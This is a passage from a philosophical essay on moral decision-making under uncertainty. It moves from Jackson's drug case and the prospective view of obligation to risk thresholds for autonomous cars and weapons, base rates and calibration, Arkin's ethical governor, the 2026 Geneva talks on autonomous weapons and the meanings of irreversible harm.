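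Engineers could make the same mistake in the night road example. "If it's a person, brake" and "if it's debris, drive on" are sensible rules once the car has identified the shape. But neither covers a shape with a 10% chance of being a person, and neither includes slowing down to look again.

### Whether the dispute is about words

Jackson's case is central to a dispute about which "ought" matters most in morality. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends the Prospective View, on which we are obliged to do what has the best prospects given our evidence. He argues from the premise that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would prescribe drug A. If the only right act were the objectively best one, she would know that prescribing drug A was wrong. He concludes that the objective view of obligation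 is false.

The philosopher Peter Graham defended the objective view in 2010 by rejecting the starting point. He argued that a conscientious person cares about how serious a wrong would be, as well as about avoiding wrongs. In his view, Jill knowingly commits a minor wrong by leaving John partly cured, because each alternative has a 50% chance of killing him, a far worse wrong. This is consistent, but a review of Zimmerman's later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that it would be odd for Jill to think she was doing wrong as she gave John a harmless drug.

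In *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, Smith (2011) turns Zimmerman's argument against his own view. In her example, a doctor named Harry can prescribe one of two treatments for a patient's tremor or do nothing. The patient might lose the use of her right foot if he does nothing, her left hand with one treatment, or her right hand with the other. Harry cannot estimate any of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing does not have the best prospects. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, because its worst outcome is much milder. She gives that outcome a value of −30, compared with −110 and −160 for the worst outcomes of the treatments.

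Harry would then be doing what he knows to be wrong on the Prospective View, just as Jill does what she knows to be wrong on the objective view. He is following the minimax rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Smith concludes that Zimmerman's argument proves nothing, because someone could use it against any account of obligation that people sometimes lack the information to apply. She doesn't infer that minimax is the true account.

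Zimmerman agreed that Harry should do nothing, and revised his view so that the only probabilities that count are those a person has actually reached and is justified in holding. Suppose Harry then finds a spare minute, works out the probabilities and sees that one of the treatments is a much better bet. Most people would say that he has discovered what he ought to do. The revised view has the drawback of implying instead that his earlier judgement was correct and that his obligation changed when he did the calculation.

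Little of this dispute concerns what anyone should do. Zimmerman and Graham would both have Jill prescribe drug A, and Zimmerman has argued that they differ only in terminology. He is right if Graham weighs each possible wrong by how likely and how serious it is, because his results will then match the prospective ranking. If Graham weighs them differently, he must explain why a conscientious doctor should sometimes choose a treatment with worse prospects. Philosophers who accept several senses of "ought" can say that Jill acts wrongly in one sense and rightly in another. Zimmerman objects that this gives her two answers when she asked for one. But she can act only on the prospective answer, so the other need not confuse her.

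The wording matters more afterwards, because Jill needs an excuse for leaving John partly cured if prescribing drug A was wrong, but has a justification and needs no excuse if it was right.

### Solving the night road

On the night road, every outcome involves either one death or none. Suppose a death has a utility of −1, whoever dies, and everything else has a utility of 0. Maximising expected utility then means choosing the act with the lowest chance of a death. This sets aside whether killing someone by braking is worse than failing to stop for them, which concerns the limits on killing under risk.

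If p is the probability that the shape is a person, then by the figures given at the start, the risk is p for driving on, 1% for braking and 0.3 × p for slowing to look again.

| Chance that the shape is a person | Drive on | Brake hard | Slow and look again | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 3% | Brake hard |
| One in thirty | 3.3% | 1% | 1% | Brake or look again |
| 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.6% | Look again |
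| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.03% | Look again |

At the original 10%, the car should brake hard. Below one in thirty, the point where 0.3 × p equals 1%, it should look again. If it couldn't look again, it would have to brake at any probability above 1%, so between 1% and one in thirty the right act depends on whether the car can look again.

In this example, driving on is never the best choice, but only because slowing down has no downside. Suppose slowing down had a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone in a vehicle behind. Driving on would then be the safest choice whenever the chance that a person is ahead fell below about one in 70,000. A real car needs a threshold like this, or it would slow down for every shadow.

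Defenders of the rule that one should maximise expected utility appeal to a mathematical result. If someone's pattern of permissible choices meets certain conditions, there is a set of utilities for which those choices are exactly the ones that maximise expected utility. One condition is the sure-thing principle. If you ought to choose an act supposing that something happens, and also ought to choose it supposing that it doesn't, you ought to choose it without knowing. The miners case is not a counterexample, because the act that would be right if the miners were in shaft A differs from the act that would be right if they were in shaft B.

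Some philosophers reject the principle because it leaves no room for extra caution about the worst cases. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences, often object for a different reason. Suppose a driver speeds through a crossing with her eyes shut and hits nobody. The standard theory gives this outcome the same utility as an equally harmless one that involved no risk. A deontologist may say she still wronged the people at the crossing. Neither objection clearly changes the answer for the night road, because the worst case for each option is one death, and the car endangers nobody only if the shape is debris and the car doesn't brake.

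### When finding out is the right act

Gathering more information is itself a decision, and it is right when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. On the night road, a car that slows to look again instead of braking removes a 1% risk to the people behind, but exposes anyone in the lane to a 30% risk. If p is the probability that someone is there, looking adds a risk of 0.3 × p. When p is 10%, the added risk is 3%, which is more than the 1% removed, so the car should brake. When p is 2%, the added risk is only 0.6%, so it should look again.

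Information can help only if it might change what one does. If a second look in thick fog would show the same blur, slowing down has to be worthwhile for another reason, such as a shorter stopping distance. If Jill could identify the cure with a harmless test, the expected utility of treating John would rise from 90 to 100. Learning where the miners are would let the rescuers save one more life, so they should not wait for a message if waiting would probably drown two. When a harm is irreversible, keeping options open may have further value, depending on what one expects to learn.

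The Prospective View also has trouble explaining why people seek information. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a conscientious person seeks advice or checks the facts because she wants to know what she must do. If her obligations depended only on what she already justifiably believed, she could find them out without gathering new evidence. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, also objects to Zimmerman's use of the agent's present evidence.

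If a car's evidence determines what it ought to do, a manufacturer could make the car's task easier by fitting worse cameras, because a car that can't detect pedestrians in the dark has no evidence that it should brake for them. I think the best reply to this objection is one Zimmerman can give, since he allows that we may be obliged to improve our evidence. When the manufacturer chose the cameras, it had good evidence that better ones would save lives, so its choice can be prospectively wrong even if the car later does the best it can with what it detects. But it is hard to explain why better evidence is worth having without mentioning the objective facts, such as whether someone is really in the road.

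### When there are no good numbers

The engineers who can only put the chance of a person between 1% and 40% can still rule out driving on. Driving on has a risk of 1% to 40%, braking 1%, and looking again 0.3% to 12%. Looking again is safer than driving on at every probability in the range. The estimate doesn't settle whether to brake or look again.

Philosophers disagree about what one ought to do in this case. Some hold that there is no determinate fact about which act is right. Others allow any act that is better than the alternative for at least one probability in the range, so the car may either brake or look again. Cautious views give more weight to the bad end of the range, where looking again has a 12% risk and braking has 1%, so the car should brake. Using the midpoint of 20.5% would also favor braking, but the midpoint reflects the engineers' inability to narrow the range, and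 the evidence doesn't support it over any other figure.

Harry's minimax rule cannot rank the acts on the night road, because the worst outcome of each is the death of one person. If we use a rule that needs no probabilities, we don't have to invent them, but the rule also treats a one in a million chance of death the same as near certainty.

The difficulty is more serious when distant consequences matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of picking up a pen with one's left hand or one's right. One choice might lead, through a long chain of causes, to more typhoons over the next thousand years. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that such ignorance is a serious problem for theories that judge an act by all its consequences. Hilary Greaves replied in a 2016 article that we can ignore the typhoons because our evidence about the two hands is perfectly balanced.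 She thinks the problem remains when the evidence on each side differs and there is no clear way to weigh it.

A commander considering an air strike may be in that position. The strike might shorten the war, or it might lead the victims' relatives to join the fighting, and some evidence supports each possibility. If thousands of lives could depend on either effect, a small change in its probability greatly changes the strike's expected value. Greaves's reply seems sufficient for most decisions on the road, because although the person in the lane might have a descendant who does something terrible, so might the person in the car behind.

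A rule that needs a probability for every outcome can also tempt a programmer who has no figure to make one up so that the program will run. Learned systems can do something similar without anyone intending it, because a network trained to output a probability will usually output one for any image, even one quite unlike its training examples. Suppose the car estimates a 2% chance that a shape is a person, but 6% of the shapes that look like this are people. The car's arithmetic is correct, but because its estimate is wrong, it looks again at a real risk of 1.8% instead of the 0.6% it calculated, when braking would have carried a risk of 1%.

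Fred Feldman argues that utilitarians who turn to expected utility because their theory is impractical don't solve the problem. Finding the probabilities may be as hard as finding out which act is best. A common reply is that expected utility is a criterion for which acts are right, and people need not calculate it to decide. A simple habit, such as slowing for anything one can't identify, might meet that criterion better than a calculation with inaccurate figures. But one still has to know which habits work. Drivers can learn this from similar cases, since the relevant consequences usually appear at once. Learning which habits work is much harder in war, or in anything else whose main effects come decades later.

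Even a good habit may fail when nobody has thought of the outcome that matters. People can be unaware of a possibility because they lack the concepts for it, have never thought of it, or have forgotten it in the moment. In *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, Zimmerman admitted that there may be no very helpful answer to someone who asks what they ought to do when they don't know what they ought to do.

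### Uncertainty about morality

Someone can know all the relevant facts and still not know what is right, because they are unsure which moral principles are true. One proposal is to act on the theory one finds most probable, but if there is a 49% chance that an act is an atrocity and a 51% chance that it is slightly better than the alternative, it seems reckless to ignore the 49%. Many philosophers therefore extend the expected utility rule to moral theories, weighting how strongly each theory favours an act by one's degree of belief in that theory. This requires a common scale for comparing theories, but it is unclear how many deaths, on a utilitarian view, are as bad as one breach of an absolute ban on killing. Others, such as Brian Weatherson, think that uncertainty about basic moral principles makes no difference to what one ought to do.

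Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, try to build this kind of uncertainty into machines. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. The robot starts with 60% of its weight on utilitarianism and 40% on a deontological rule to help people in immediate danger. Because it can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, it reduces the weight of utilitarianism to 20% when it assesses the insulin room. The patient's room then scores 1.2 and the insulin room 0.2, so the robot saves the patient.

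With the original weights the scores would have been 1.2 and 0.6, so the adjustment doesn't change the choice in this example. Szabo and Modgil prove that in other cases the robot can choose an act that every one of its moral theories ranks below the alternative, because it weights the theories differently for different acts. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and think it may not be a defect. I find it hard to see why a robot should reject the act that all its theories favour. Doubt about the blockade is doubt about a fact, and a utilitarian can already allow for it by using probabilities, so it isn't obviously a reason to have less confidence in utilitarianism.

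### What a machine would need

A machine can do what it prospectively ought to do without working it out. Engineers could do the arithmetic for the night road in advance and program the car to brake whenever the chance of a person is above one in thirty. This would work until the situation changed. If another car is following so closely that hard braking has a one in twenty chance of killing someone in it, the threshold for braking should rise from one in thirty to one in six. At a one in ten chance of a person, the car should now look again instead of braking. A car that kept the old threshold would brake anyway, even if that threshold was sensible on the road for which the engineers chose it.

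To follow the prospective ought across such changes, the car needs estimates of both dangers that match how often people are actually hurt. It also needs to treat looking again as an option, which is hard because it must estimate what it is likely to learn and whether it would still have time to act on it. Someone also has to decide how bad each possible outcome would be. If the car's estimates are unreliable for shapes unlike its training examples, it needs a way to detect this and a cautious way to act when it does.

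All of this takes time and computing power. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a trade-off between breadth, which is how many people and interactions a decision-maker represents, and depth, which is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. With half a second left, a car might not have time both to consider a cyclist in the next lane and to calculate more exactly where the car behind will stop. The paper's formal model measures the loss from simplifying the situation and stopping the calculation early, but leaves out uncertainty about how the world works. A machine on a real road has to deal with that uncertainty as well as limited time and computing power, and may have to stop calculating before it can determine whether another step would have changed the answer.

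It can also be unclear what evidence a machine has. The Uber vehicle in Tempe, for example, kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. If the vehicle's evidence includes everything its sensors recorded, it had strong evidence that something was moving into its path, and it prospectively ought to have braked sooner. If its evidence includes only what the software kept, the case for braking was weaker until shortly before the crash. On the second view, the people who wrote software that discarded the positions made the more important mistake.

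## How sure one must be before taking a life

In the arithmetic for the night road, every death counted as equally bad, however it came about. That made little difference there, because the car kills someone whether it hits the person ahead or causes a crash behind. But many people think that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one, and some think it is always wrong, however many lives it would save. Philosophers call this an absolute constraint. It is easy enough to follow if one knows who is innocent, but a soldier who sees a car approaching a checkpoint without slowing down doesn't know whether the driver is.

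The ban can't cover every act that might kill an innocent person, because almost any act might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is plainly permissible despite a small risk of hitting a pedestrian. Limiting the ban to cases where the victim is certainly innocent would be no better. Hardly anything is certain, so the ban would almost never apply, and the soldier could shoot any driver with the slightest chance of being a bomber.

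A natural compromise is to permit an act that might kill an innocent person only if the chance that it will is below some cut-off, such as 5%. There may be no deep reason to choose 5% over 4% or 6%, but the same is true of speed limits. A cut-off has a worse problem when someone has to make more than one such choice.

### Two skiers

The problem comes from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Michael Smith, 2006). Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Under his moral theory, he should kill people who are deliberately trying to kill others, but must never kill anyone who endangers others without knowing it. He can't tell whether either skier means to kill.

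Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the cut-off is 5%. Judged separately, each shooting is permitted. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the marksman may not shoot both. In general, if each has a probability p of being innocent, the combined risk is 2p − p². Whatever the cut-off, a value of p just below it gives a combined risk above it.

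Judging each shot separately and ignoring the total risk seems implausible, because whether the marksman may kill both skiers would then depend on how many bullets he uses. The theory would permit him to kill them with two separate shots. But if he had one bullet left and were skilful enough to kill both with it, the theory would forbid that shot because it carries the full 7.84% risk, even though the victims and the total risk are the same.

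Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answered in 2008 that the cut-off should apply to each possible victim. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly killed. This handles the original case well, but risk can also build up for one person. If a sniper fires twice past a hostage, and each shot has a 4% chance of killing her, she faces a total risk of 7.84% although each shot stays below the cut-off. The philosopher Michael Huemer added that, under the proposal, it would be better to expose many people to risks just below the cut-off than one person to a risk just above it. With a cut-off of 5%, it would be better to expose 100 people to a 4.9% risk each, of whom about five would die, than to expose a single person to a 5.1% risk.

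Innocent deaths add up quickly when a weapon applies one rule many times. If it kills 100 people who each had a 4% chance of being innocent, on average four of them will be innocent, and the chance that none is innocent is below 2%. Whoever approves the rule can calculate this beforehand.

### Weighing instead of banning

*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) considers a cut-off modelled on criminal trials, under which one may kill only if it is beyond reasonable doubt that the target is liable to be killed. Lazar concludes that this approach faces insurmountable obstacles, and that people who believe in constraints on killing would do better to fit them into decision theory.

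Lazar points out in *Duty and Doubt* that a utility can measure how strongly all the moral reasons, including duties, support an outcome, rather than how pleasant or beneficial the outcome is. A full description of an outcome also includes the act that led to it, so a death one caused can count for more than a death one failed to prevent. People who think the end doesn't always justify the means may therefore be able to maximise expected utility, even though they can't accept the common defence that doing so produces the most value in the long run. Lazar thinks philosophers urgently need to develop a version of decision theory that includes duties, because engineers build artificial agents on probability and decision theory. Without it, he warns, those agents will all be consequentialists, for whom only the value of the outcome counts.

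There are several ways to put a ban on killing into such a theory. The strictest ranks acts first by their chance of breaking the ban, and uses the number of lives saved only to break ties. The marksman would then have to let 20 people die to avoid a one in a million chance of shooting an innocent skier. Ignoring very small probabilities avoids this result, but then the theory needs a cut-off again.

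A more flexible method puts a ceiling on the value of saving lives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving any number of people is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Killing someone who is certainly innocent is then always wrong, as the absolutist wants. But if enough lives are at stake, one may take up to a 10% risk of killing an innocent person, because 10% of 1,000 is 100. The drawback is that near the ceiling, saving more lives adds almost no value. A rescuer who has already saved thousands would have very little reason to save another hundred.

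If the ban on killing innocent people isn't absolute, no ceiling on the risk of killing one is necessary, because one can count killing an innocent person as some number of times worse than failing to save one.

### Deriving a threshold

Let k be that number, and let p be the probability that a person whom a guard has in his sights is a real attacker. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that a real attacker will kill exactly one person unless the guard shoots, that the shot always works, and that the death of a real attacker doesn't count against shooting. Holding fire then leads to one unprevented death with probability p. Shooting kills an innocent person with probability 1 − p, and that is k times as bad. Shooting is therefore the better choice when

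p > k × (1 − p), or equivalently p > k/(1 + k).

If killing an innocent person is no worse than failing to save one, the guard needs to be more than 50% sure. If it is four times as bad, he needs to be more than 80% sure, and if it is ten times as bad, about 91%.

The threshold also depends on how many people the attacker would kill. If he would kill n people, it becomes k/(n + k).

| How many times worse killing is (k) | Threshold with one life at stake | Threshold with ten lives at stake |
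|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 80% | 29% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% |

If k is 4 and a suspected bomber would kill ten people, the guard may shoot him when he is 30% likely to be a bomber and 70% likely to be harmless. Many people will find this hard to accept. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) similarly objects that the usual practice of balancing military against humanitarian considerations would sometimes let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably civilians. He attributes this partly to the practice ignoring the difference between killing and letting die. The table shows that including that difference doesn't solve the problem if enough lives are at stake.

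Haque therefore adds a minimum level of certainty. A soldier may intentionally kill someone only if he reasonably believes that the person is a combatant, however the expected harms compare. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises and falls with the harm a mistake would do. In the example, holding fire leads to three deaths on average and shooting to 0.7 innocent deaths. Someone who accepts Haque's rule must think it is wrong to target a person one believes to be harmless, even when holding fire leads to more deaths. The case for the rule looks stronger if one doubts the estimate of ten deaths, which a frightened guard could easily exaggerate.

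The simplifying assumptions mostly lower the threshold. If a real attacker has only a 50% chance of killing his one victim, the threshold for k = 4 rises from 80% to 89%. A fighter asleep in a barracks may never kill anyone. Haque thinks that, except in rare cases, a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat requires conclusive reason to believe the person is a combatant.

### Who chooses the weight

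Any firing threshold implies a value of k, even if nobody has thought about it. With one life at stake, a threshold t implies k = t/(1 − t). Expertise in sensors doesn't qualify an engineer to choose k, but an engineer who picks a 95% threshold because the figure is familiar from statistics has in effect decided that killing an innocent person is 19 times as bad as failing to save one. A 99% threshold implies that it is 99 times as bad.

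One might try to set k by asking what the people exposed to the danger would accept. If everyone shared equally in the risks of dying in an attack and of being shot by mistake, each person would be safest with a k of 1, because that threshold keeps innocent deaths lowest. But at a real checkpoint, the soldiers get most of the protection, while the villagers who drive past every day bear most of the risk of being shot by mistake. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. By that standard, the villagers could reasonably insist on a higher k than the soldiers would choose, and it seems wrong to leave the choice to the army alone.

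If killing is worse than failing to save because of the victim's claim not to be killed, then k should be the same for a machine that risks no life of its own. A driver has that claim whether a soldier or a robot is aiming at him. But the loss if the guard holds fire does change. Suppose a robot stands alone at the checkpoint and its destruction is one hundredth as bad as a death. With a k of 4, its threshold rises from 80% to 99.75%. If people are standing behind the robot, their lives are also at stake and the threshold goes back down.

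Many people also think that someone in danger may give extra weight to his own life. If a soldier may count his life double, his threshold falls from 80% to 67%. A robot has no life to favour, so a rule that is fair to soldiers would be too lax for it. Armies could object that soldiers owe special protection to one another, and that a robot acts on their behalf. This may justify giving the troops' lives some extra weight when the robot guards them, but it doesn't justify any when the robot guards only itself.

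Haque also argues that soldiers must accept as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty, and must hold their fire if they are unwilling or unable to do so. Once they are certain enough, they must still take further precautions unless these would increase their own risk by substantially more than they would reduce the risk to civilians. If a robot can drive up to the car and look through the window without endangering a soldier, an army that uses one would have much less excuse for shooting from a distance.

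### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a guard may shoot only if the probability that a person is an attacker is at least 80%. The guard has a detector that raises the alarm for 95% of real attackers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of harmless people (its specificity). The probability that someone who sets off the alarm is an attacker depends on both figures and on how common attackers are, which statisticians call the base rate. Without the base rate, the guard cannot tell whether an alarm meets the 80% threshold.

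If 10,000 people pass the checkpoint and 1% are attackers, 100 are attackers and 9,900 are harmless. The alarm sounds for 95 of the attackers and for 5% of the harmless people, which is 495. Of the 590 alarms, only 95 are correct, or about 16%. A guard who shot at every alarm would kill more than five harmless people for each attacker.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If b is the base rate:

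P(attacker given an alarm) = 0.95b / (0.95b + 0.05(1 − b))

| Attackers among the people seen | Correct alarms | Above the 80% threshold (k = 4)? | Above the 91% threshold (k = 10)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | No | No |
| 1% | 16% | No | No |
| 5% | 50% | No | No |
| 20% | 83% | Yes | No |
| 50% | 95% | Yes | Yes |

The same detector could therefore be good enough at a besieged outpost but far from good enough in a market town. To be right about 80% of the people it flags in the town, where 1% of people are attackers, it would have to clear about 99.8% of harmless people. If a second detector with the same accuracy flagged the same person, the probability that the person is an attacker would rise from 16% to 78%, assuming the two detectors make mistakes independently. But two cameras looking at the same long object in the same poor light will probably make the same mistake.

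The detector is much more useful for deciding whom not to shoot. Of the 9,410 people who pass without an alarm, only five are attackers. An alarm could also justify stopping and searching a car, since a mistaken search does far less harm than a mistaken killing.

When attackers are rare, a soldier who correctly identifies 95% of attackers and 95% of harmless drivers would also be wrong about most of the people he took for attackers. A manufacturer that shows its weapon is at least as accurate as soldiers in a test has given a reason to prefer the weapon, but has not shown that either is accurate enough to justify shooting.

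### When the probabilities are wrong

The threshold applies to the true chance that someone is an attacker, given the evidence, but a machine has only an estimate of that chance. Its estimates are calibrated if they match how often the events occur, so that about 80% of the people it gives an 80% chance of being attackers really are attackers. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because at the checkpoint where 1% of people are attackers, a system that assigned 1% to everybody would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help tell attackers from anyone else.

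A system can also lose its calibration without any change in its software. Suppose engineers adjust the detector at the outpost where 20% of people are attackers, so that it correctly reports an 83% probability with each alarm. The army then moves it to the market town. It still reports 83%, so a weapon with an 80% threshold would fire at every alarm, even though only 16% of the alarms are now correct.

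Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, though in wartime they may have to guess it. Changes in how people look or behave are harder to correct for. A detector that learned in winter to associate long thin objects with rifles may mistake farmers' tools for rifles at harvest time. Opponents also try to cause such failures. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that methods of defeating sensors have advanced along with the sensors, and that some armed groups deliberately avoid looking different from civilians. An enemy who learns which cues a detector relies on can change them within days.

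Ratings can also be well calibrated on average but far off for particular groups. If half the people rated at 80% are uniformed men with rifles, of whom 95% are fighters, and the other half are men digging by the road, of whom 65% are fighters, the rating is correct on average. But with a k of 4, the weapon would be right to fire on the uniformed men and wrong to fire on the diggers.

It takes many cases to check whether a high probability is accurate. Checking 300 targets and finding no mistakes would only just rule out an error rate of 1% at the 95% confidence level scientists commonly use. In war, someone would have to establish who each of those 300 people was, and for many strikes this is impossible. Engineers may be able to say only that a target's chance of being a fighter is between 60% and 95%. That range falls on both sides of an 80% threshold, so they couldn't tell whether the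 target meets it.

### In case of doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, provides that in case of doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools, places of worship and other objects normally used for civilian purposes.

Read literally, Article 50 would rule out an attack if there were any doubt. An army that followed that reading would hardly be able to fight, and Schmitt and Schauss argue that states have never behaved as if this were the law. The diplomats who drafted the article debated how to make it clearer, but they left open how much doubt counts. They rejected a proposal by Belgium and the United Kingdom to end the presumption once there were reasonable grounds for supposing that the person was about to commit a hostile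 act.

States differ on how much doubt should prevent an attack. The British military manual presumes that someone is a civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that this rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar reservation when it joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to the protocol, and its 2016 manual denied that the presumption binds every state as customary law, though it still prohibited attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative considerations. In 2013 the US government adopted a much stricter standard for strikes on suspected terrorists outside active war zones, as a policy rather than an interpretation of the law. It required "near certainty" about the target and about sparing non-combatants.

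The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, doesn't require a fixed level of certainty either. In its 2009 guidance, it asks for as much certainty as can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to the troops or to protected people. These factors include the stakes in the threshold formula, described in words instead of numbers.

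Some scholars want more definite standards. The law professor Geoffrey Corn borrows a scale from American search law. Attacking enemy soldiers or equipment would require only reasonable suspicion, attacking an object that civilians normally use would require probable cause, and attacking a civilian for joining the fighting would require that he more likely than not had done so. For unconventional targets away from active fighting, Corn suggests something like clear and convincing proof. *Killing in the Fog of War* sets a higher minimum. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he isn't, and must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. A reasonable belief might be enough for an insurgent leader, but killing someone who may only do minor paperwork for an armed group might require near certainty.

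*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies to Haque that a preponderance of the evidence, roughly more than 50%, is enough. The threshold formula gives the same figure when k is 1 and one life is at stake. The paper also argues that demanding more certainty because killing is worse than letting die would count that difference twice, and that the difference deserves little weight anyway among combatants, who have special duties to one another. The charge of double-counting would be fair if the minimum already reflected the difference, but it is hard to see how a 50% threshold does, since it treats both mistakes as equally bad.

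Schmitt and Schauss refuse to name a threshold because they think the right amount of certainty depends on the situation. They write formulas to show how the factors interact, but warn readers not to calculate attacks with them. In one of their examples, a person digging a hole beside a road may or may not be planting a bomb. A human commander can judge such a case without putting a number on his doubt, and others can later ask whether his judgement was reasonable. A weapon that acts alone needs an internal threshold for firing, whether its makers specified it or training produced it. The British exception for protecting troops would also have much less force if only the weapon were in danger.

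### The ethical governor

Arkin, the roboticist who counts a robot's lack of fear as an advantage, has proposed building legal limits into a weapon through an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. In the design he published in the late 2000s, one part of the software proposes an action, such as firing at a vehicle, and the governor checks it before the weapon can act.

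By default, the governor forbids the weapon to fire. It lifts that ban only if the mission's orders require the attack and the attack breaks no prohibition taken from the law of war or the rules of engagement. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and civilian property and looks for a weapon and a firing position that would reduce it. If the remaining harm is too great for the military importance of the target, the governor blocks the attack.

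Unlike the list of forbidden actions that Scheutz's engineers gave their robot, this design gives the weapon a safe option when no attack is permissible, because in most situations it can hold fire. It also lets lawyers read and argue about the rules before anyone uses the weapon. Critics who think machines cannot kill for the right reasons would still object.

A more practical difficulty is that the governor's rules apply to statements such as "the target is a combatant" and "there is a hospital within range of the blast", which software must first produce from sensor readings, maps and intelligence. If a statement is false, the governor can apply its rules perfectly and still approve an unlawful killing. If a governor were connected to the detector in the market town and treated every alarm as proof that someone was an attacker, it would follow all its rules and approve 590 shootings, 495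 of them of harmless people.

Arkin could reply that the software should classify someone as a combatant only when the probability is very high. This is sensible, and it would make the governor useful where the evidence is good, such as on the open sea or in an empty desert. The most important moral decision in the system is then how high that probability must be. The governor can't set this threshold, because it receives only the resulting classification. Its estimate of civilian harm is likewise no better than its information about who is in the building.

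### The talks in Geneva

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Existing law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, already applies to these weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. No protocol deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

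The convention's group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contained elements for a possible agreement but left the agreement's legal form open. The convention's 128 member states then met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations urged the states to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

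The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a binding treaty. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding. News's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding agreement was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. About 100 countries had asked for binding rules soon, but InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Some observers and former military officials think governments should be prepared to consider a process outside it.

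Any agreement must also define which systems it covers. Prompt Media distinguishes autonomous weapons from Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli military has reportedly used to help identify suspected targets in Gaza. A system that only recommends targets leaves the decision to a person, at least formally. But its recommendations are subject to the same base rates as the alarms at the checkpoint, and an officer who automatically approves each one does not make them more accurate.

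The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. If they did, nobody would have to decide how sure a machine must be that a person is a fighter before it attacks him. The weapons still allowed would need a threshold of certainty for attacking vehicles and buildings, and one that mistook a bus for a troop carrier could kill the people inside.

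## What makes a harm irreversible, and when that is a reason to wait

A soldier who stops a bus because he mistakes it for a troop carrier can apologise and let it drive on. If he fires a missile at it and kills the passengers, he cannot undo the mistake. Most people think he should therefore be slower to fire than to stop the bus. Whether this is only because death is such a large loss, or also because it is final, depends partly on what "irreversible" means.

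### Three meanings of "irreversible"

In one sense everything is irreversible, because time runs one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If an afternoon of tennis is as irreversible as death, irreversibility cannot explain why we should be more careful about death. *Irreversible Loss* (Spiekermann, 2022) answers this objection by proposing a narrower conception of irreversibility.

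People who call a harm irreversible usually mean one of three things. They may mean that nobody can restore the earlier state, as when a species dies out. They may mean that restoring it would be very slow, expensive or unreliable, which makes irreversibility a matter of degree. A felled forest can grow back in a century or two, and surgeons can reverse some sterilisations, though the operation is expensive and often fails. Or they may mean that an act removes options that would have been worth having later. Economists mostly use the word in this third sense. A firm that builds a factory cannot recover the money if demand falls, and it has given up the option of waiting to see whether demand would fall.

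A harm can become irreversible in practice while it is still physically possible to undo. Officials could abandon a half-built road and replant the land, for example, but they rarely do. Sunstein cites a ruling in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, gave this reluctance as a reason for courts to halt some projects until officials have studied the environmental effects.

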